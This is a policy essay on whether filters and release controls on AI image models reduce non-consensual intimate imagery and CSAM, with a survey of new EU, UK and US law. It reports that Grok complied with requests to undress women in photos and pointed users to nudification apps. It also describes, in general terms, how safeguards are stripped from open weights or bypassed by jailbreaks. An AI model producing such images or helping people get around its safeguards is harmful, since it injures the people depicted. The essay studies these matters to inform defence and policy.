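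Who else could intervene depends on which tools these people use. A company that supplies a model through an API can cut off a careless app if it notices the misuse. The developer of an open-weight model can't, and a business that sells fake nudes has a strong incentive to remove any safeguard in the weights by retraining the model. Abusive services can also run on hosted models, as Microsoft alleges in its case against the Storm-2139 network.

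### Which restrictions affect whom

The evidence suggests four rough groups of misusers, although people can belong to more than one.

| Group | Usual tools | Restrictions that can affect them | Restrictions that mostly can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users of a mainstream chatbot | Whatever is already open, such as Grok | The provider's filters, account bans and logging | Removing models from hosting sites |
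| Customers of nudification sites and face-swap apps | Hosted services, often on unknown models | Filters in the app, app-store testing, action by payment and web-hosting companies | Filters on other companies' chatbots |
| Hobbyists who make NCII at home | Open-weight models and LoRAs | Removing models from hosting sites, which makes them harder to find; erasure, until someone retrains the model | Prompt and output filters, account rules |
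| CSAM offenders on dark-web forums | Open-weight models that they retrain and trade privately | Police work; clean training data and erasure, to the extent that they make retraining slower | Filters and logging on hosted services, which they avoid |

The debate about open and closed models is least helpful for the second group. These people don't have the weights, and most of them probably couldn't use them. They face few restrictions because the operator chose not to add any, or because nobody made the operator do so. Operators may also be easier to act against than their number suggests, because 104 of the 181 nudification sites relied on one company, Cloudflare, to deliver or protect their pages, and many belonged to the same few owners. The institute warns that the sites could quickly switch to another supplier, so companies would have to act together.

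Rewards also matter. In October 2025, the most mentioned app in the Reddit study changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and take back credits. Mentions fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Promoters had apparently been promoting it to earn credits, and some moved to its competitors. The study can't show whether fewer people used the app.

Casual users' behavior after a refusal is harder to establish. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 33,000 posts on X in February 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance, and more than 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Many people evidently kept asking Grok. Those who stopped may have given up or switched to another tool.

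Grok sometimes referred X users to nudification services. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report by Patane for the research company Graphika, describes users who replied to pictures of women by asking Grok which app had made them or which app was best. Grok's answers named services and linked to their websites. A filter that covers only pictures would miss these replies, so a provider also has to check the chatbot's text.

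## Is a restriction worth having when a comparable model can be downloaded?

Anyone whom ChatGPT refuses can download another image model and run it with no filter at all. Critics of restrictions conclude that the refusal was pointless. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A comparable model without the restriction is available elsewhere.
2. A determined misuser will switch to that model after a refusal.
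3. So the restriction prevents no misuse.
4. The restriction does block some honest requests.
5. So it burdens only honest users, and the provider might as well drop it.

The first premise is true of some models and some kinds of misuse. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that the open-weight model Qwen-Image-2.1 runs on a home computer's graphics card and makes a good picture in under 30 seconds. Other models need much more powerful hardware. In November Nvidia released the weights of an image model whose reference setup uses four H100 data-centre processors, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (凤凰网, 2026).

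Whether a model is comparable also depends on what the misuser wants. AI Forensics tested nine popular open models, and seven undressed the woman in a photograph, so a comparable model can be downloaded for making fake nudes. This is less true for forging a bank statement, because a downloadable model that garbles small print can't replace a restricted one that renders it legibly.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, but the third step follows only if every misuser is determined. Most of the people who made the Grok pictures in January probably weren't. Who is able to misuse a model can also change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four tiers of user, from ordinary people who can't alter a model to organisations with resources like a developer's. Once one skilled team has published a model without its safeguards,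 ordinary users can do what only experts could do before, even if they are no more determined.

The fourth premise is true, but the first undermines the conclusion the sceptic draws from it. If a comparable model is so easy to get that every misuser switches to it, honest users can switch too, and a refusal barely inconveniences them. If switching is hard enough to trouble a horror illustrator, it will also deter some misusers. The sceptic can reply that misusers want their pictures more than honest users do. A persistent harasser probably does want them more than someone making a birthday card, but a bored teenager probably doesn't want them more than an illustrator on a deadline.

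### Counting what a restriction prevents

A simple formula shows how much depends on the mixture of misusers. For each group, let $N$ be the number of attempts, $b$ the share that the restriction blocks, and $d$ the share of those blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. Then

$$\text{misuse prevented} = \sum_{\text{groups}} N \times b \times (1 - d)$$

Suppose a service receives 900 attempts from casual misusers and 100 from determined ones. It blocks 95% of the casual attempts, and a fifth of those succeed elsewhere. It blocks half of the determined attempts, and 95% of those succeed elsewhere. (All these numbers are invented.) The restriction prevents

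$$900 \times 0.95 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 684 + 2.5 \approx 687$$

The sceptic is right that the restriction does little to stop the determined group, where it prevents only two or three misuses out of 100, but it prevents more misuse in total than the sceptic thinks.

Now suppose that free one-click websites appear, and 80% of the blocked casual attempts succeed there:

$$900 \times 0.95 \times 0.2 + 2.5 \approx 174$$

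The filter works as well as before but prevents only a quarter as much. Improving it would hardly help, since blocking every casual attempt would prevent only nine more. If action against the websites brought the 80% down to 50%, the same filter would prevent 430. A provider may therefore get more from its filter by supporting action against nudification sites than by continuing to tune it.

Suppose, in the same example, that the service receives 100,000 requests in all and its filters wrongly refuse 0.7% of the 99,000 honest ones, the rate OpenAI found on realistic requests in 2025. That makes 693 wrongful refusals, or about one for each misuse prevented in the first case and four in the second. Wrongly refusing four harmless requests, such as for a picture of a vampire, seems justified if it prevents one fake nude, but not if it prevents one rude cartoon.

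The value of $d$ also depends on what other providers do. A refusal from ChatGPT achieves more when Gemini also refuses. If companies dropped their filters because people could go to a competitor, each company that did so would make the first premise more true.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every misuse equally. If the determined attempts were a hundred times as harmful as the casual ones, the 2.5 that the restriction prevents would count as 250, which is still less than 684 but no longer negligible.

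It also counts a restriction as a complete failure if a blocked user gets a poor picture elsewhere. This is too pessimistic for a forged news photograph, because a clumsy forgery fools fewer people. It is closer to right for a fake nude, which can humiliate the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake.

Repeated use could reverse the result. In the first case, 171 casual attempts are blocked and then succeed elsewhere. Suppose that each of these users wanted one picture but, having found a tool that never refuses, goes on to make $k$. The casual attempts then give

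$$855 - 171k$$

pictures prevented, which is negative once $k$ is above five. In the second case, where 80% succeed elsewhere, the limit is only 1.25. A restriction could therefore increase the number of abusive pictures by introducing people to worse tools. This is more likely with someone who installs a model at home than with someone who pays a website for each picture. None of the research on misusers has measured either $k$ or $d$, so one can't rule it out.

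Deterrence is one reason to have the restriction. People who expect a refusal or a ban may never try, and the attempts they would have made aren't counted in $N$. Grok's one-click editing evidently encouraged attempts instead. A provider that counts only blocked requests will miss the benefit of deterrence.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the case for keeping a model behind an interface months before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion.

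Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the software or apply them through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls, for instance by retraining the model. Shevlane argues that use controls are worth little without modification and reproduction controls, and that the latter are much easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's computers.

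Shevlane argues that publishing most of a model and holding back the dangerous part doesn't work, because there is no point at which a user knows enough to use the model well but not enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. Users could generate no text without that code, but they could find a substitute online and then use the model in full. Image models present the same difficulty, since the same weights can generate a picture of a life-drawing class or a fake nude.

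An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies power over everybody else. Shevlane accepts that developers may be the wrong people to set the rules, and suggests that governments or independent bodies do it instead. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume, because someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say in how others use it. This matters a great deal for intimate images, since a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her isn't helped by being able to download the same model.

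A more serious weakness of structured access is that it controls a particular model, not the ability to make a certain kind of picture. It can't do much about fake nudes when other developers have released models that make them. This doesn't refute Shevlane, but it makes structured access more valuable for new abilities than for old ones.

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, gave more weight to the dangers of keeping models closed in her 2023 account of the gradient from closed to open release. More open release lets outsiders audit a model more thoroughly but makes misuse harder for the developer to control. Closed models leave the decisions to a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, and the models' filters reflect those companies' values. For example, filters may not distinguish sexual content from non-sexual nudity, and blocking socially sensitive subjects can remove whole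 groups of people from the pictures.

Solaiman concludes that different models may belong at different levels of openness, and that no single control is enough. But the middle levels can be hard to maintain. Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still thinks limiting downloads to approved users creates a useful barrier, even though those users can pass the files on.

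### How much does one more open model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted a more precise way to argue about open release. They ask for a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Their method has six steps, which they applied to digitally altered intimate images:

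1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Describe the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take pictures down, and a non-profit coordinates the removal of known ones.
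4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result far more easily than Photoshop.
5. Ask how easily society can defend itself. Many image models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading, but it is feasible to act against models made specifically for abuse.
6. State the uncertainties. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones.

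Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and looked hard to defend against. But they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws. AI has since become far better at hacking, so that judgment may well be out of date. They also found the evidence incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they assessed, and they warned against assuming that closed models are safer without checking how well their safeguards work.

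The answer depends on the baseline, which changes as new models are released. In 2024, a developer could compare an open image model with Photoshop. A developer releasing one now can compare it with Qwen-Image-2.1 and everything before it, and say truthfully that it adds very little risk. The next developer can say the same. Tse and colleagues object that small increases can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable by itself. If every release raised the total risk by a hypothetical 5%, 15 releases would more than double it. By late September, the text-to-image ranking from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, listed 20 open-weight entries from 2026, though many were variants of the same few models.

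Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they have some reason to look for a compromise. They write that the question is often which release channel to use, not whether to release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its language model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and finally published the weights.

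They also recommend matching the amount of testing to how close a model is to the best closed ones, with lighter checks for models well below that level. This may suit the general-purpose models the framework covers, whose newest abilities are the main worry, but it would work badly for image models. An image model well behind the leaders could pass with light checks and still do a lot of harm, because making a fake nude doesn't require the newest model.

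There is little sign that image-model developers do even basic safety work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the technical documents for six image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. The documents for two models contained a few sentences on removing unsafe training data. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, testing it against tampering or releasing it in stages. The survey covers only what developers wrote in these documents, so it can miss safeguards they used. For example, its entry for FLUX relies on one technical report, but Black Forest Labs describes more safeguards in its model card.

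### What open release is good for

Much of what is known about safeguards in image models comes from research on open weights. Researchers developed concept erasure and the test for illegal LoRAs by working inside downloaded models, which customers of an ordinary API can't do. Open weights also let other people repeat an experiment. By contrast, OpenAI has retired DALL·E 3, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests that measured how often the model refused harmless prompts.

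Open weights help with privacy too. A surgeon who wants to show a patient the likely result of an operation can run a model inside the hospital without sending the patient's photograph to a technology company. Small firms can build on models they could not afford to train, which gives the large providers some competition. People can also adapt these models to languages or styles that those providers neglect.

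Artistic freedom is the benefit that prompt restrictions most directly limit. Kapoor and colleagues argue that one company decides what is acceptable in a closed model, while an open model lets others decide differently. OpenAI's head of model behavior conceded part of this in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written when the company launched image generation in GPT-4o. She wrote that AI company employees shouldn't decide what people may create. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make a person look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. She also thought developers undervalue small everyday pleasures, such as a good meme, because they compare them with the worst thing that could happen.

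These benefits have limits. Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data still can't trace where its biases came from. More competition among models doesn't reduce dependence on the few companies that supply the chips. Nvidia's licence for its November model allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, so a small design firm couldn't lawfully build a business on it.

A developer can also provide some of the benefits without releasing the weights. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send the developer a tool for examining the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. Casper and colleagues discuss putting part of the model on the user's computer and keeping the rest on a server. With a diffusion model, the two parts would have to exchange data at every denoising step, which would be slow. An attacker might also be able to reconstruct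 the missing part if it is small. Neither arrangement does much for an artist who wants to make pictures the developer dislikes.

These are good reasons for somebody to release open models, but not for OpenAI to drop ChatGPT's filters. If anything, an artist who can use an open model has less need for ChatGPT to be permissive.

### Buying time

A restriction on the best model can delay some misuse until an open model is as good, even if every restriction eventually becomes pointless. The delay's length depends on how one measures quality.

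Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* shows people two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and turns their votes into Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by $\Delta$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* does the same for changes to an existing picture. These were the scores in late September 2026:

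| Task | Best open-weight model (Qwen-Image-2.1) | Google's Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | Best closed model (GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from text | 1035 | 1100 | 1195 |
| Editing a picture | 1074 | 1099 | 1181 |

Qwen-Image-2.1 was about level with Seedream 4.0, a closed model from September 2025, at generating images from text, but it was still behind Nano Banana Pro. That puts open models roughly 10 to 12 months behind closed ones. The delay was once shorter, as an open model in the ranking matched DALL·E 3 five months after its September 2023 release.

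The gap in editing matters more for NCII. Open models are many months behind, but the difference in quality is small. Nano Banana Pro was ten months old and still ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1, yet by the formula people would prefer it only 54% of the time, and the best closed model about 65% of the time. On 16 November, Arena (2026), another site that ranks models by votes, still listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open editor. Its score was 90% of the leader's, but that is a difference of about 150 points, so the leader should win about seven comparisons in ten.

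Newer open models may have narrowed the gap. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a small open-weight model that came first in the company's own tests, ahead of two closed models. But one of those was FLUX.2 [pro], which scored only 1002 in the September text-to-image ranking, so this doesn't show that open models have reached the top. According to 凤凰网, Nvidia's full image-making system beat GPT Image 2, from April 2026, on several benchmarks and lost on two others. On the benchmarks it won, the gap would be seven months. However, those scores are for the full system, and Nvidia released the weights for only one component of it.

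Downloadable image models seem to lag further behind closed ones than downloadable AI models do in general. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap on its general capabilities index has averaged four months since January 2026. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international scientific review, described the gap as less than a year and shrinking.

Suppose the restriction in the earlier example prevents 687 misuses a month until an open model catches up and 174 a month afterwards. An 11-month lead would then prevent about 5,600 more misuses than no lead. But this applies only to misuse that requires the best model. The lead is worth very little for fake nudes, which older open models already make, and more for forged documents or any new ability that open models don't yet have.

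The delay also gives others time to prepare, for instance by improving detection tools or how platforms remove pictures. Solaiman notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Ten months is enough for some of that work, but the 12 days before Stable Diffusion leaked were too few. If nobody does the work, the restriction still postpones some harm, but society is no better prepared when the open model arrives.

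### False assurance

A restriction can also do harm if people assume it has solved the problem. In 2025, Hugging Face already banned sexual content made without consent, and its executives had publicly called for an end to deepfake pornography. But Transformer found models on the site plainly meant for making such pornography, including one that had been there for almost five months. After the journalists sent the company a list of addresses, it removed some but not all of the models, and it did not ban the people who had uploaded most of them. Anyone relying on the written policy would have thought the site much safer than it was.

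Safeguards in the weights carry the same danger. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can lead reviewers to think a safeguard is more durable than it is, and Casper and colleagues note that a defence may withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another. Suppose a school buys an image app because the maker says its model can't draw nudity. If that is true only of typed prompts, the school may have gone without a filter it needed.

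This harm should be subtracted from the misuse that a restriction prevents. The filter in the second example prevented 174 misuses, so it would do more harm than good if people who trusted it gave up other precautions that would have prevented 175. A provider can reduce this risk without changing the filter, by publishing how much the filter misses and whether the tests covered uploaded photographs and retrained copies of the model.

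## What does the law now require, and of whom?

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make NCII or CSAM and lack adequate safeguards, so image-model providers can no longer decide for themselves how much their filters there should catch. Britain has made it an offence to make or supply tools for producing such images, while the main American federal law covers images someone has already published. A company can therefore meet all its legal duties even when one of its users commits a crime.

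### The person who makes or shares a picture

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became US law in May 2025. It is now a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the picture is a real photograph or a realistic AI fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. Threatening to publish such a picture is a separate crime.

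The word "publish" leaves a large gap, because somebody who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a home computer hasn't committed this offence, whichever tool they used. (Other federal laws already forbid making CSAM.) In England and Wales, by contrast, it has been an offence since February 2026 to create a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it.

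The EU ban on using a forbidden system applies only to a "deployer" who uses it to make the forbidden pictures. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer. The ban therefore covers a business that makes fake nudes for money, but a teenager who makes one of a classmate is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise producing such pictures and then making them public by June 2027, but it doesn't cover fakes that stay private.

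### The service that runs a model

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act. It forbids anyone to place a system on the EU market, or put it into service, if the system's intended purpose is to make NCII or CSAM. A nudification site is the obvious example. The ban also applies to a system with an innocent purpose, such as a chatbot that draws, if all of these are true:

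1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden pictures a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get those pictures "without requiring significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" the pictures, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

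A system isn't illegal merely because it can generate nudes or has produced a single anomalous forbidden picture. The law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden pictures. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting usage and detecting abuse. A hosted service can apparently comply through interface-level restrictions alone if they work well enough.

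The law doesn't set a maximum failure rate for filters. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests from Reuters' reporters in late January 2026, and a court would be very unlikely to call that reliable. OpenAI's Images 2.5 showed a violating picture for about 0.5% of the sexual prompts in a deliberately difficult test, which would probably pass. The law also doesn't settle whether to judge a filter by its failure rate or by the number of victims. A service that received a million such requests and stopped 99.5% of them would still make 5,000 pictures. The standard will presumably rise, since a filter that matches the state of the art today may not do so in two years.

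"Demonstrably" may be the most useful word in the recital, because it means a provider needs evidence. OpenAI's system cards don't show what share of sexual pictures its filters caught, so the company would have to give a regulator figures it hasn't published.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) called for a clear allocation of liability while legislators were still negotiating the text. It argued that companies with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when other people misuse their systems or jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their limits). The final law gives companies only part of that protection. Providers must allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, unless these involve significant technical modification, so they can't excuse a well-known jailbreak by blaming the user.

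The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, published the day the ban took effect, announced draft guidelines that are the closest thing to an official answer. The Commission is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply with the ban before the guidelines are final. Even the final version may leave some doubt, because the Commission's earlier guidelines on prohibited practices are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

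The ban on NCII is also narrower than much of the public debate. It covers realistic pictures that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and female breasts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover pictures of strangers in ordinary bikinis, which Grok made in huge numbers. It also doesn't cover brightening an existing nude or changing its background, although that exception doesn't extend to CSAM. A system intended for nude pictures of real adults can be legal with their explicit consent, but the provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

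The ban does not cover forged news photographs, for which the AI Act relies on labels. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that 2 December was also the deadline for generative systems already on the market before August to start marking their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. A label may help a newspaper identify a forgery, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one.

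The EU's AI Office enforces the ban, with some exceptions, when a system's provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. That should cover ChatGPT's image tool. A small company that builds an app on somebody else's model normally answers to a national authority.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky points out, it is whichever is *lower*. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, but a nudification business with 40 employees and a turnover of €2 million could be fined only up to €140,000. The lower limit is meant to protect start-ups, but it also benefits the kind of company the ban mainly targets. Authorities can still order such a business to stop, which may deter it more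 than the fine.

### Minnesota's attempt

The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains no comparable standard for filters. Minnesota tried to go further with a law against apps and websites that use AI to make explicit pictures of real people without their consent. xAI challenged the law, and by early October 2026 the company had blocked the state from enforcing it while the case continues, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026). The challenge probably rested on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to the same article.

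Laws of this kind face a real free-speech objection. American courts have sometimes treated making digital content as protected expression, and a provider that risks a penalty whenever its filter fails has good reason to block lawful nudity, satire and art as well. The argument for such a law is that a fake nude of a private person adds almost nothing to public debate, and that a rule about publication takes effect only after the victim has been humiliated.

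The EU's legislators faced the same objection and responded by drafting their ban narrowly. It covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, exempts pictures made with the person's consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards in systems with an innocent purpose. Similar drafting might not be enough in the United States, where courts are usually stricter about laws that restrict speech because of its content.

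### The developer who publishes weights

A developer that publishes model weights with working code, as Stability AI did in 2022, would be unwise to assume that it is exempt from the EU ban. The ban applies to AI *systems*, which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them. GPT Image 2 is a model, while ChatGPT's image tool is a system that uses one. A bare file of weights is therefore arguably outside the ban until somebody adds the software needed to run it. But the recitals discuss what counts as a reasonable correction after an open-source release, which would make little sense if the ban never applied to one. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems also doesn't cover prohibited practices.

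If the ban does apply, a lot depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Typing a clever prompt clearly doesn't, and retraining a model on thousands of new pictures surely does. The common cases fall in between, such as switching off a separate filter, which may take one line of code, or adding a LoRA that somebody else trained, which may take a few clicks.

If neither removing a filter nor adding a LoRA is a significant change, a removable filter gives the developer little protection, and even concept erasure may not be enough once a LoRA that reverses it is available. If both are significant, a developer could comply by including a filter that it knows many users will switch off. I expect courts to treat the two differently, because a developer can easily foresee that people will remove an optional filter but has much less influence over add-ons that strangers train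 later.

The provider must also respond when people bypass its safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. For an open-weight model, that probably means publishing a corrected version and removing the old one from the official page, but not retrieving every copy.

British law concentrates on tools made for abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, ministers said they would use the same bill to ban nudification tools.

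The nudification offences are now sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. Parliament must therefore have passed them, and since a bill becomes law as a whole, the CSAM offence presumably passed too. The Home Office published the guidance on 15 October, but the page gives no starting date for the offences, and different parts of a British Act often take effect at different times.

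A possession offence can apply where a filter cannot, such as to a model on a private disk. Under the bill's wording, a LoRA trained on abuse images is a tool adapted to generate CSAM, so keeping one is a crime even if its owner has not yet made a picture. A general-purpose model that could be misused in the same way does not fit that wording, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international hotline network INHOPE, describes a provisional EU agreement in June on similar criminal rules, covering AI systems designed or adapted to produce CSAM. The EU must still formally adopt the rules, and member states must then write them into national law.

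Because generating CSAM can be illegal even as a test, the British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised bodies, such as AI developers and child-safety charities, test whether models can produce it. The proposal did not require testing, so a developer could choose not to find out. The EU ban also allows testing, but only where national law already provides a defence for it.

### The sites that distribute pictures and models

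Since May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act. The duty applies mainly to sites and apps where users post content for others. X must therefore take down a fake nude that @Grok has posted, but the Act doesn't require xAI to stop Grok from making a slightly different one. A nudification site that delivers its pictures privately probably has no removal duty.

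The Act protects platforms that remove a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. With two days to decide and no penalty for removing too much, a platform will presumably take down some pictures that it should have kept.

EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, which Shultz, Heumann and colleagues criticize in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Eight of the 50 appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online, but the evidence for many others was only a leftover search result, which in some cases may never have led to a picture.

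The researchers also found 22 members on what they call gateway sites, where a page about a named person links to AI tools for making fakes. Such a page may contain no fake and run no model, so its owner can easily avoid both a removal rule and a ban on AI systems. Shultz and colleagues want EU law to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and to require app stores, payment providers and web hosts to check whom they serve.

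On 2 December the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. It made the request under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce such risks.

Model-sharing sites are harder to classify. A site that only stores someone else's model is probably not its provider under the AI Act, though the Digital Services Act gives the site reason to act once it learns that something it hosts is illegal. Hugging Face also runs other people's apps on its own computers, which makes it less clear who has put the system into service.

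Senator Maggie Hassan raised this question two days after AI Forensics published its audit of Hugging Face. In a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee, she asked the company to describe the roles of the platform, the app's operator, the model's developer and any outside supplier in preventing misuse. She also asked how many apps the company had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed, and whether it had ever tried the filters it called technically impossible. She asked for answers by 20 August. The letter puts political pressure on Hugging Face but doesn't oblige it to add a filter.

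### Which rules can a filter satisfy?

| Rule | Can filters and account rules satisfy it? | Does it still matter once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, for systems with an innocent purpose | Yes, if they reliably prevent the pictures | Yes, but it is unclear whether a removable filter is enough |
| EU ban, for systems intended to make the pictures | No, though a system for consenting adults can be legal | Yes, for anyone who offers such a system in the EU |
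| British offences for abusive tools | Probably not, if the tool's purpose is abuse | Yes, including for altered copies and add-ons |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | No, the platform needs a way to receive and act on requests | Yes, whichever tool made the picture |
| Criminal laws on making or publishing pictures | No, they apply to the user | Yes, whichever tool the user chose |

The EU ban can also apply to people who had no part in training the model. A hobbyist who builds a public image editor from open weights probably becomes the provider of a new system, even if it is free, and then needs the safeguards that the original developer couldn't impose. On this reading, many of the unfiltered apps on Hugging Face could be illegal in the EU. The letter published by the Joint Economic Committee cites AI Forensics' finding that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed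 a woman on request. For apps like these, the forbidden pictures are evidently foreseeable and reproducible. But to enforce the ban, a regulator has to find the hobbyist, who may be anonymous and live outside the EU.

Someone who runs the same model at home for personal use has no duty to filter anything, so only criminal law applies to them.
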